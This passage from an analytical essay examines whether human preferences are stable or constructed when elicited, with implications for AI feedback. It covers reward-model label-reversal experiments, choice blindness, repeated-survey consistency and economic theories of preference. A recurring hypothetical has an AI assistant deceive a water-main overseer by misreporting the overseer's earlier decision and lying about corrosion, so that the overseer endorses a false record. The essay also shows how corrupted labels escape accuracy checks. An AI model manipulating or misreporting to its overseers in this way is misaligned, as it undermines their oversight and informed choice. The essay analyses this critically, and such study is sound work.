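The 91% figure suggests that raters would seldom catch a reversed label if someone showed it to them for confirmation. It does not estimate how many training labels are wrong. Wu's website recorded each participant's real choice before showing the wrong answer, so the missed swaps added no false labels to a dataset. Errors can still affect much of a real dataset. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that affected the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it months after release by reading the data.

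To measure the damage, Wu randomly reversed some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on them. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers for a small model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took 32.6%. Accuracy, which is how often the model scores the chosen answer higher, hardly changed. The table gives results for the small model, and its last column shows how often a statistical test detected the damage when comparing one damaged model with one trained on the original labels.

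| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test against a clean model finds the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain why accuracy is so insensitive. If raters prefer A to B with probability p, and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, the labels will favour A with probability p′, where

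p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

As long as s is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of one half as p. Suppose raters prefer A 90% of the time, which gives a gap of 2.2 between the scores. Reversing 16% of the labels lowers A's apparent win rate to 77% and shrinks the gap to 1.2. But A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

The damage is much worse if the reversed labels are concentrated on pairs with similar scores. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest gaps in score or those with the smallest. Most of the signal remained after the large-gap pairs were reversed, but reversing the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed it. In that case the small model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%).

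Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. During training, each pair affects the scores with weight 1 − σ(d), where d is the current score gap in favour of the chosen answer. For a correct label, this weight is 0.5 at a tie but only 0.05 at a gap of 3, so once the model has learned the obvious differences, it is mostly learning subtle ones. If the labels on close pairs are wrong, little correct evidence about subtle differences remains. A wrong label on an obvious pair has an even larger weight, 0.95, but many other pairs presumably show the same difference correctly and outweigh it. Mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Strandberg's participants were less confident about the answers whose swaps they accepted, and errors that people overlook will tend to fall where their preferences are weak.

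Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and judged the picks with the undamaged one. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random. The damaged model still gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who watched only those scores would think selection was working.

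Developers can detect the damage only by comparing models. An accuracy of 66% might be the best possible with a dataset, or better labels might have raised it to 67%. To tell which, a developer needs a model trained on labels known to be clean, or several models trained on each version of the data, which is enough to detect the reversal of even 10% of labels. Developers rarely have either. Wu's test labels were untouched, but the labels developers use to measure accuracy would often come from the same raters as the training labels and share their errors.

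All of these measurements treat the dataset's original labels as correct. This is reasonable for studying reversed labels, but Wu's participants agreed with the original labels only slightly more often than chance. Where raters had no preference between two answers, reversing the label changes what the model learns but doesn't make it reflect their preferences any less accurately.

### Does blindness show that there was no preference?

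Wu presents the results as evidence that people construct preferences during elicitation. The human experiment supports this only weakly, because people could miss a swap for several other reasons. Participants read two unfamiliar passages once, then saw one of them alone and unlabeled. To object, they had to remember which passage they had chosen and trust that memory even though the website presented the other one as their choice. Someone who orders one of two unfamiliar wines and gets the other may drink it without complaint, even if they consistently prefer the one they ordered when they taste both.

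People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured the pupils of people who chose between images on a computer, because pupils widen with surprise. In one experiment 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in another 23 chose between faces. Participants objected to 56% of the swapped photographs and 60% of the swapped faces, but their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention.

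The researchers then revealed the trick and asked participants to point out the swapped pairs on a sheet. Participants identified 83% of the photograph swaps they had not reported, and 29% of the face swaps. Grassi and colleagues count these as covert detections, which make up about 65% of all unreported swaps. Ten people in the first experiment never objected, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

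Grassi and colleagues call this evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Another research group attributes wider pupils during unreported swaps to mental effort rather than awareness, and asking people to pick out swaps after telling them about the swaps only indirectly tests what they noticed at the time. The low figure for faces also leaves open the possibility that some people really missed the swaps, although faces are hard to remember. Still, failing to report a swap is clearly poor evidence that someone missed it. In Wu's experiment, the participants who gave reasons that fitted their original choice may have remembered that choice. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a developer, who collects only labels. It still matters to the argument that preferences are constructed at elicitation, because someone who remembers a choice and defends it without mentioning the swap may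 have had a preference all along.

Strandberg and colleagues' data allow a more direct test. If people accept swaps because they have no view, they should also change sides often when nobody interferes. In the first experiment, people accepted 52% of swaps, and after a week 12% of their unswapped answers had changed sides. Suppose all of those changes happened on statements where the person would have accepted a swap. Then 12 out of every 52 such answers, or 23%, would have changed sides anyway, and the other 77% would have stayed on the same side. For the second experiment, the same calculation gives 66% staying on the same side. So at least about two thirds of the answers that people would have given up after a swap would otherwise have stayed on the same side for a week. Some of this stability could come from people remembering their first answer, which is also a problem for other repeated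 measurements of preferences.

The change in later ratings is better evidence for construction than the failure to object. It suggests that people base a judgment partly on what they believe they said before, so a false belief about an earlier answer affects the next one. But the researchers also clearly tampered with the answers. The tablet's report of what participants had answered was false even if they had made up their minds only a minute earlier. As in the anchoring experiments, random assignment let the researchers measure the effect, and this time they also had people's original answers.

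### What an overseer's endorsement is worth

Suppose the overseer of the water main chooses on Monday to replace it, and on Friday the assistant asks why they chose to repair it. The overseer mentions the short road closure and signs the form. Anyone who reads the file will find a decision, a sensible explanation and a signature, all from the same person.

The detection rates suggest that a person's endorsement of a record of their judgment is weak evidence that the record is true. If people endorse a false record 91% of the time, as in Wu's experiment, and always endorse a true one, an endorsement multiplies the odds that the record is true by 1/0.91, or about 1.1. Someone who thought the record was 50% likely to be true should move to 52%. At the acceptance rate Strandberg and colleagues found, about half, the odds double and 50% becomes 67%. An overseer with a strong view or some reason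 for suspicion would probably catch more false records. A detailed and confident explanation adds little evidence, since Johansson and colleagues found that people explained swapped and real choices equally well.

This is a problem for any definition of acceptable influence that depends on whether the person endorses the result on reflection, one of the criteria Kanwal and Tran propose. An assistant that misreports the person's earlier judgment could get them to endorse its version, and asking them for reasons might strengthen the effect. A record that the assistant cannot edit would expose the switch between Monday and Friday, but not how much the assistant's presentation had shaped the choice on Monday.

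## Repeated measurement: whether people give the same answer twice

A person with a settled preference should give the same answer when asked the same question again, if nothing relevant has changed. Political scientists began checking this in the 1950s by interviewing the same voters every two years. More recently, researchers have given people the same moral dilemmas more than once over a week or two, and have searched AI feedback data for items that one rater scored more than once. All of these researchers found that people often change their answers, but they disagree about why.

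### Voters who seemed to flip a coin

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Respondents were far more consistent about which party they identified with. They were least consistent about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

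If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers from 1958 should have predicted those from 1960 better than their answers from 1956 did. In fact the two sets predicted them equally well. Converse concluded that the public contains two groups. One has opinions that never change, and the other answers at random. If a share s of people belong to the first group, the proportion who take the same side twice is

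s + (1 − s) / 2

If 13 people in 20 give the same answer twice, the estimated share with real opinions is s = 0.3. On power and housing, where the model fitted almost perfectly, Converse put this share at less than 20% of the electorate. The model fitted the other issues less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had really changed their minds about those. Political scientists call the random answers "non-attitudes", because the people who give them hold no view on the question.

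However, a population in which nobody flips a coin can produce the same figures. If everyone leans towards one side and picks it 77% of the time, with equal numbers leaning each way, then 65% of people give the same answer in any two interviews and 47.5% do in all three. The proportions are the same if 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% flip coins. When a question has two possible answers, three interviews can rule out gradual change, but they can't distinguish people without opinions from people with weak ones.

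### Vague questions and mixed feelings

The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that nearly everyone has a stable attitude, and that answers vary because survey questions, like all language, are vague. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) write that Converse blamed "vague minds" for the variation, while Achen blamed "vague questions".

Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers on it, almost as stable as party loyalty, so the questions worked for people who cared. But a vague question may be hardest for someone who has never thought about the subject, in which case the two explanations describe the same difficulty. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reanalysis of the same interviews, rejects the claim that only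 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a person can hold an attitude and still vary in how they express it.

Zaller and Feldman suggest that many people have too many opinions on an issue rather than too few. In 1987, interviewers telephoned 457 Americans, and a month later they reached 360 of them again. They asked what came to mind on three issues, including whether the government should guarantee everyone a standard of living. Over the two interviews, about two thirds of people mentioned reasons on both sides of an issue. Jennifer Hochschild had earlier described a man who could not decide about guaranteed incomes. He thought most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who refused to work.

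*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and have no ready-made opinion as specific as the survey question, so they answer from a sample of considerations that happen to be at the top of their heads. Suppose the overseer of a water main has ten considerations in mind, six of which favour replacing the pipe, and answers each time from one that comes up at random. The overseer will choose replacement 60% of the time and give the same answer on two occasions only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Two coin flips would match 50% of the time, so the overseer's answers are barely more consistent than chance, even after long thought about the problem.

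### Who should get the kidney

Voters can change their minds in two years, so a shorter interval gives a cleaner test. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session and attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The researchers analysed data from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which showed each repeated pair twice per session.

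In one hard pair, patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years and be able to work longer hours, but was obese and had waited three years. Participants chose A 53% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the second study, people departed from their own more frequent choice 12% to 14% of the time, compared with no more than 1% on three easy pairs.

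These rates are not directly comparable with Converse's because they measure how often people depart from their more frequent choice, which even someone flipping a coin does at most half the time. The averages and the spread between people imply that two answers by the same person to a hard pair would differ about 17% to 20% of the time. In Converse's interviews, which were two years apart, answers differed 35% of the time.

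Many participants in the kidney study judged the same pair 20 times, so their answers can also show who was choosing at random and who leaned towards one option. Someone choosing at random would usually pick their more frequent answer 10 to 13 times out of 20, or 50% to 65% of the time. Depending on the pair, 15 to 23 participants never changed their answer, and only eight or nine picked their favourite less than 70% of the time. The others were in between. Most people who varied therefore had a preference of some strength, and Converse's division into fixed opinions and random answers doesn't fit these choices well.

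Carelessness doesn't explain much of the variation either. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. People were less consistent when the two scores were close, as the Bradley–Terry model would predict. Some may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case they could pick either one without changing their view.

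To compare sessions on more than the repeated pairs, the researchers trained a separate predictive model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, while models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. People therefore appeared only slightly more consistent with themselves than with strangers, though some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 choices. Even for a simulated participant who always followed a fixed rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time.

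### Legitimate change or noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions, about 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients who differed in up to eight features, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

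People with unstable preferences are harder to model. The researchers divided participants by how often they changed their answers and by how much the models fitted to their successive sessions differed. When a neural network was trained on one person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. For the most unstable group, the individual networks also tended to become less accurate the more questions had passed since training.

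Higher error is partly unavoidable and does not by itself mean that a model has learned someone's preferences incorrectly. If a person departs from their usual choice 15% of the time for no discoverable reason, a model that always predicts the usual choice will still be wrong 15% of the time. The growth in error over time is more informative, because random variation around a fixed preference would not make old data less useful than new data.

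Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes, such as a new view reached by reflection, and ignore changes caused by tiredness or distraction. In their study, participants who were more consistent came to rely increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them, and it is impossible to tell from their choices alone which kind of change this was. They may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, as people did with the unpleasant noises in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment, in which case the later answers are better.

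The researchers conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that developers should also ask people for their reasons. However, participants' accounts of how they decided only partly matched their choices. The most consistent participants relied on few features but said that more of them mattered. The choice-blindness experiments are another reason to be cautious about such accounts.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

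Repeating questions is expensive, and many researchers want to ask fewer of them. One way is active learning, in which a computer uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next question that should reveal the most about their preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method assumes preferences are stable and do not depend on the order of the questions.

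They tested the method on simulated people whose preferences changed after a number of questions. Some began to use a simpler rule, some a more complex one, and some changed their preferences entirely. When the options had few features, a Bayesian version of active learning recovered well and soon did better than random questions. When there were many features and the change was drastic, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions using answers that no longer applied. Active learning worked well when answers were noisier for options close in value. When the preferences themselves varied from one question to the next, it kept its advantage over random questions only if the variation was small.

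The kidney experiments also suggest a problem with active learning. One common form picks the pair whose answer the current model predicts with the least confidence. These pairs give the most information about where a person's preference switches from one option to the other, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people are also least consistent on them. This method therefore collects an unusually large share of its data where preferences are weakest.

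The method also has a machine choose the order of questions. If early questions influence moral judgments the way the first anchor influenced prices in the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, two people with the same initial views could end up with different recorded preferences because one chance difference in their answers led to different questions. The simulations don't test this directly, since the preferences changed after a number of questions, regardless of what was asked. A developer could test it by giving some people the adaptive sequence and others a random one, then asking both groups the same final questions.

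### Inconsistent raters in AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two datasets of human feedback on AI. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers compared pairs of similar items that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

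In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers sorted these pairs into four categories by what they thought had caused the difference.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
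| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

It is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three scores for the greeting, and they would make poor training data. But the person may have had a view of the greeting and been unsure how to use the scale. A faultless reply to "Hello" might deserve 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because nothing in it deserves praise.

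The percentages in the table are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are. The researchers included only pairs with scores at least 15 points apart, which excludes identical items that received similar scores. The three scores for the greeting would also make up three of the 44 pairs. The categories depend on whether the researchers could imagine a reasonable basis for a preference. They could not imagine one for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such pairs as non-attitudes. They then cited the link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but that link follows largely from how they defined the categories. They acknowledge that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

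The wider PRISM figure has a more basic problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In most of the others, one person gave different scores to different answers, as raters are supposed to do. A check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. This rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. If it measured how unreliably people score the same thing, it should fall as the items become more alike.

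PluriHarms has no repeated prompts. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar requests, three of which one researcher judged equivalent. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across the three equivalent pairs, 17% of scores differed by more than 30 points. This is fair evidence that wording matters, although a rater who does not know what boron does in a reactor might think one request sounds worse.

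In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one request to score higher. In one pair, for example, one request asked how a school records pupils' grades and the other asked what personal details it records. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful request higher by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues count these responses as consistent when they analyse the pairs in detail. The 36% figure therefore includes many people who noticed a difference the researchers also thought was real.

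### Strict raters and the top of the scale

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters distort judgments of harm. They report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, and that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If so, unstable judgments make training data more permissive.

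This result depends on how they measured consistency. They did not ask anyone the same question twice. They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect if they picked the same number of that rater's scores at random:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random group

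Raters who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary, so they might look consistent for that reason alone. The three equivalent pairs show a similar effect at the bottom of the scale. For a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, which had an average score of 6, 89% of raters scored the two questions within 15 points of each other. Only 58% to 63% did so for the two pairs with average scores between 48 and 80.

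Dividing by the rater's own variation removes the simplest form of this problem. Someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 varies little within a theme but also little overall, so the ratio need not be low. But the correction fails when a rater reaches the top of the scale in some themes and not in others. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, from mildly to extremely harmful. A strict rater scores all five at 100, and a more lenient one scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The strict rater has a ratio of zero as long as their scores vary elsewhere, while the lenient rater has a higher one. Yet both might give the same scores if asked again, and the lenient rater has told the developer more about the prompts.

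The strong negative correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm score (r = −0.65) could therefore arise even if every rater would give the same scores twice. Removing "inconsistent" raters might then remove people with a more lenient or more discriminating view of harm. A developer could check whether raters are stable by asking the same people to score the same prompts again.

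The 18.6% is also difficult to interpret. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The researchers do not say how many prompts there were. If the 18.6% combines both counts, there were about 150, and removing the inconsistent raters would have changed only about 11% of verdicts. Any change of raters will reverse some close verdicts, so the researchers would also need to show how many change when they draw from a random half.

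The study's proposal is more convincing than its estimates. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5% to 8% of items for each rater, with at least 20 other items in between, which would add about 5% to the cost. Developers could also reword some items or reverse the order of the answers. With 20 repeated comparisons, the measured consistency of a rater who is truly consistent 80% of the time will usually fall between 62% and 98%. That is precise enough to catch most people who answer at random, but not to rank careful raters. The recommended test also assumes that people with a real preference almost always repeat it, but the kidney experiments show that people with a clear leaning often don't.

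### Stable answers can be manipulated ones

Asking again can't reveal an influence that is present both times. If the assistant always begins with how long each pipe will last, the overseer of the water main may choose replacement every time. Changing the order would expose this, but not the lie about corrosion, because an overseer who believes the lie can keep choosing repair however the question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is not enough for validity, and mention raters who consistently misread a question.

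The opposite mistake is to treat every changed answer as damage. The overseer who switched to replacement after checking with the supplier would look inconsistent. A developer who discarded or averaged this overseer's answers would lose the better-informed answer.

Repeated measurement gives developers an estimate of how often people change their answers without an AI's influence. If about 20% of overseers change their minds about a hard choice anyway, a 20% rate of switching after they talk to an assistant is not evidence of tampering. The direction of the changes is more informative. If people's answers vary randomly around steady preferences, about as many should switch from repairing a pipe to replacing it as the other way around. If 20 overseers switch and 19 of them move towards repair, something has almost certainly influenced them as a group, but it could be a lie, the order of the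 options on the page or a true fact about the pipe.

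## Theories of what lies beneath a constructed preference

Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about what these experiments imply. Some think people have no preference at all before they are asked, others that they have a stable ranking, and others that they have something less definite than a ranking. Step 2 of the argument that tampering is undefined is the claim that some preferences do not exist until somebody elicits them, so its truth depends on which of these views is right.

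### Construction from nothing

Slovic opens his review with a baseball joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used in 1990. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The third umpire represents the view that a preference comes into existence when someone asks for it.

This can't be true of all preferences. Almost all the business students valued the keyboard above the trackball, whatever number they had started from. Some people in the kidney studies gave the same answer to a hard pair every time. People with nothing in mind beforehand would not answer so consistently.

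Slovic makes a narrower claim, about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The strategies he lists, such as relying on the most important attribute or ignoring what the options have in common, also work only if people already value some things. Even the third umpire is judging a pitch that crossed the plate at a certain height. The experiments therefore fit better with a weaker form of construction, in which people have aims and likings beforehand but no fixed way of combining them. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people have many goals with no common measure and that there may be nothing for them to maximise.

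### Preferences that experience uncovers

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had tried to discredit the preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that everyone has a coherent set of preferences but may need practice to find it. According to this "discovered preference hypothesis", as Sugden (2024) describes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, people make biased choices when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough experience and strong enough incentives, their choices come to reflect a stable underlying preference order.

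The best evidence for it comes from the gap between buying and selling prices. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews several experiments in which such gaps shrank as people repeated an auction. The most experienced sports card traders showed the smallest gap. People who had lost money to a money pump also gave more consistent answers about new gambles, including hypothetical ones where the prize was seeing a grizzly bear.

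However, people may be following prices rather than discovering what they want. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the price is above what most people offered. When people sell in such an auction, the price is below what most of them asked. If everyone moves towards the last price they saw, buyers will raise their bids and sellers will lower their asking prices, and the gap will close even though nobody has learned how much they value a mug. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) compared this auction with one in which ten people took part and the ninth-highest bid set the price. That price is below most bids, and buyers lowered their bids. Sellers saw prices above what most of them had asked, and they raised their asking prices. If bids and asking prices reflected a stable underlying value, they should not have depended on the auction's rules.

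When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this drift in an experiment, the gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not decrease. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (2009), Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that a little market experience removed the usual reversal and that more experience produced the opposite one.

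Even in theory, a market corrects only some mistakes. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to someone who bids $8. If the price is $6, the bidder loses $1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $9 they buy nothing, and if it is $4 they get a bargain, so the mistake costs them nothing in either case. Loomes and colleagues show that repeated auctions should therefore reveal the true value only for people whose bids are close to the price. A rater comparing AI answers gets even less correction, because they usually lose nothing by choosing the answer they like less.

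Practice could also create a preference instead of uncovering one. Hoeffler and Ariely describe a parent buying a first pushchair, who doesn't know whether a heavy one is better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to steer. A parent who has owned a heavy one is sure that light is better. The second parent's answers should be more stable whether practice created the preference or uncovered it. But if practice uncovers preferences, similar people should end up with the same one whichever pushchair they bought first. The effect of the auction's rules, and the anchors that still affected prices after nine rounds of unpleasant noise, suggest that similar people often end up with different preferences.

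### Dispositions that elicitation brings out

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that research on construction had gone too far. In his view, people also have inherent preferences, dispositions they may be unaware of until they meet the right option, and any method of asking brings these out imperfectly. Someone who has never eaten coriander has no opinion about it but may already be disposed to find that it tastes of soap, so the first mouthful would not create their dislike from nothing.

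This explains several results that strong construction does not. People in the kidney studies tended to favour one patient but did not always choose that patient. Students' liking for short commutes and private offices shifted while they chose a job, then returned to its earlier level.

But a stable disposition need not favour the same option in all circumstances. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers ordered a free snack for the following week. Those who ordered in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who ordered after lunch, even when the snacks were to be delivered at the same time of day. A worker may have a stable disposition to order an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five o'clock. Similarly, the overseer of the water main is disposed to choose replacement when the assistant begins with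 the life of the pipe, and repair when it begins with the road. Both dispositions existed before anyone asked, but together they do not rank the two plans.

### Purifying a preference

Many economists try to get past such conflicts by working out what a person would choose without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, trace it through the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take the most prominently displayed food. The director can't just give customers what they want, because what they want depends on the display. Sunstein and Thaler recommend the display that makes customers better off by their own judgment. They explain that judgment as what people would choose with full attention, complete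 information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) proposed a way to calculate a purified preference. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The doctor fits a model of the patient's answers that allows for distorted probabilities and an exaggerated fear of losses, then removes both distortions and follows the preferences that remain. Xing's Δ, the difference in value that a rater would find after full deliberation, is also a purified preference.

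To purify a choice, one has to know which part of it is error. Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that choices alone can't show which part that is, even with a rule that favours simple explanations. The same behaviour fits someone who pursues their preferences imperfectly and someone who is trying to frustrate their own preferences. Tan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. The kidney data give a reason to be cautious about that weighting, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. Someone may hesitate because they are thinking more carefully or only because the choice is close.

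Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner inside each person whose wishes are distorted by ordinary psychology. They imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but without a rule for weighing pleasure against health, he can't work out which is better. He also feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by following it. If someone insists that a rational being must rank the two, SuperReasoner can make up a ranking, but it would not be one that Joe already had.

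*The econ within or the econ above* defends *preference purification* by arguing that it need not describe a being inside the head. The paper bases the idea on whether a person's attitudes are consistent with one another, not on how the person reasons. This avoids the inner agent, but consistency alone doesn't determine whether Joe should always take the cake or always take the fruit. Hausman also disputed the criticism of purification, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within* that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

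Kahneman gave a more psychological defence in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought people often know which of their conflicting answers better expresses their "true self". He and Tversky had asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing either the original ticket or the same amount of cash. People who considered the lost ticket first and refused to buy another often changed their answer when they then considered the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first and decided to buy kept to that decision when they considered the lost ticket. But when Kahneman showed people their conflicting answers about saving lives and letting people die, they were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer was really theirs. These were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people's views about their true selves are any more stable than their other judgments. If Kahneman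 was right, purification works for only some conflicts.

Infante and colleagues accept that it works where there is an objective standard. Electricity from two suppliers is the same product, so a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. The false report about corrosion is similar, because correcting it shows what the overseer would have chosen with the facts. They also don't object to regularisation, their term for tidying inconsistent answers so that a model can use them, as long as nobody claims to have found a hidden preference. Regularisation fairly describes what a reward model does, since it assigns one score to each answer even when the raters' choices are cyclical.

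### A ranking with gaps

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid guessing at hidden preferences and keep only the comparisons on which a person's choices agree. Let C(X, d) be the options that someone is willing to choose from a set X under a frame d, where a frame is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an evaluator considers irrelevant. The unambiguous choice relation, P*, is then:

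x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any admitted pair (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

P* ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any admitted frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so nobody could use it to build a money pump. It also never ranks an available alternative above the option the person chose under an admitted frame, and any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs.

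Suppose the overseer of the water main has two further plans besides replacement and repair, all at the same cost. Relining the pipe closes the road for two weeks and lasts thirty years, while a patch closes it for one week and lasts two years. The assistant can describe the life of the pipe first, describe the road first, or put all the figures in one table. The overseer's rankings, from best to worst, are:

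- Pipe first: replace, reline, repair, patch
- Road first: reline, repair, patch, replace
- One table: reline, replace, repair, patch

If the overseer always picks the highest-ranked plan available, the six comparisons come out as follows.

| Comparison | Pipe first | Road first | One table | Unambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reline or repair | Reline | Reline | Reline | Reline above repair |
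| Reline or patch | Reline | Reline | Reline | Reline above patch |
| Repair or patch | Repair | Repair | Repair | Repair above patch |
| Reline or replace | Replace | Reline | Reline | None |
| Replace or repair | Replace | Repair | Replace | None |
| Replace or patch | Replace | Patch | Replace | None |

The three comparisons that survive form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. If an assistant gets the overseer to choose a patch over a repair, it has moved them away from what they would choose under every admitted frame, so P* gives a baseline for a charge of tampering. P* gives no such baseline if the assistant moves them from relining to replacement by describing the pipe's lifespan first, because it leaves that pair unranked.

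P* does not count how many frames favour each plan, so it does not rank relining above replacement just because two frames favour relining and one favours replacement. An evaluator therefore has to decide only which contexts to include, not how often each one occurs.

Bernheim and Rangel also apply the relation to the anchoring experiments. Suppose the anchor moved one person's price for hearing the unpleasant noise from 40 to 60 cents, as it moved the group averages. That person would accept 70 cents and refuse 30 cents under either anchor. Only offers between 40 and 60 cents have no baseline, because whether the person accepts them depends on the anchor.

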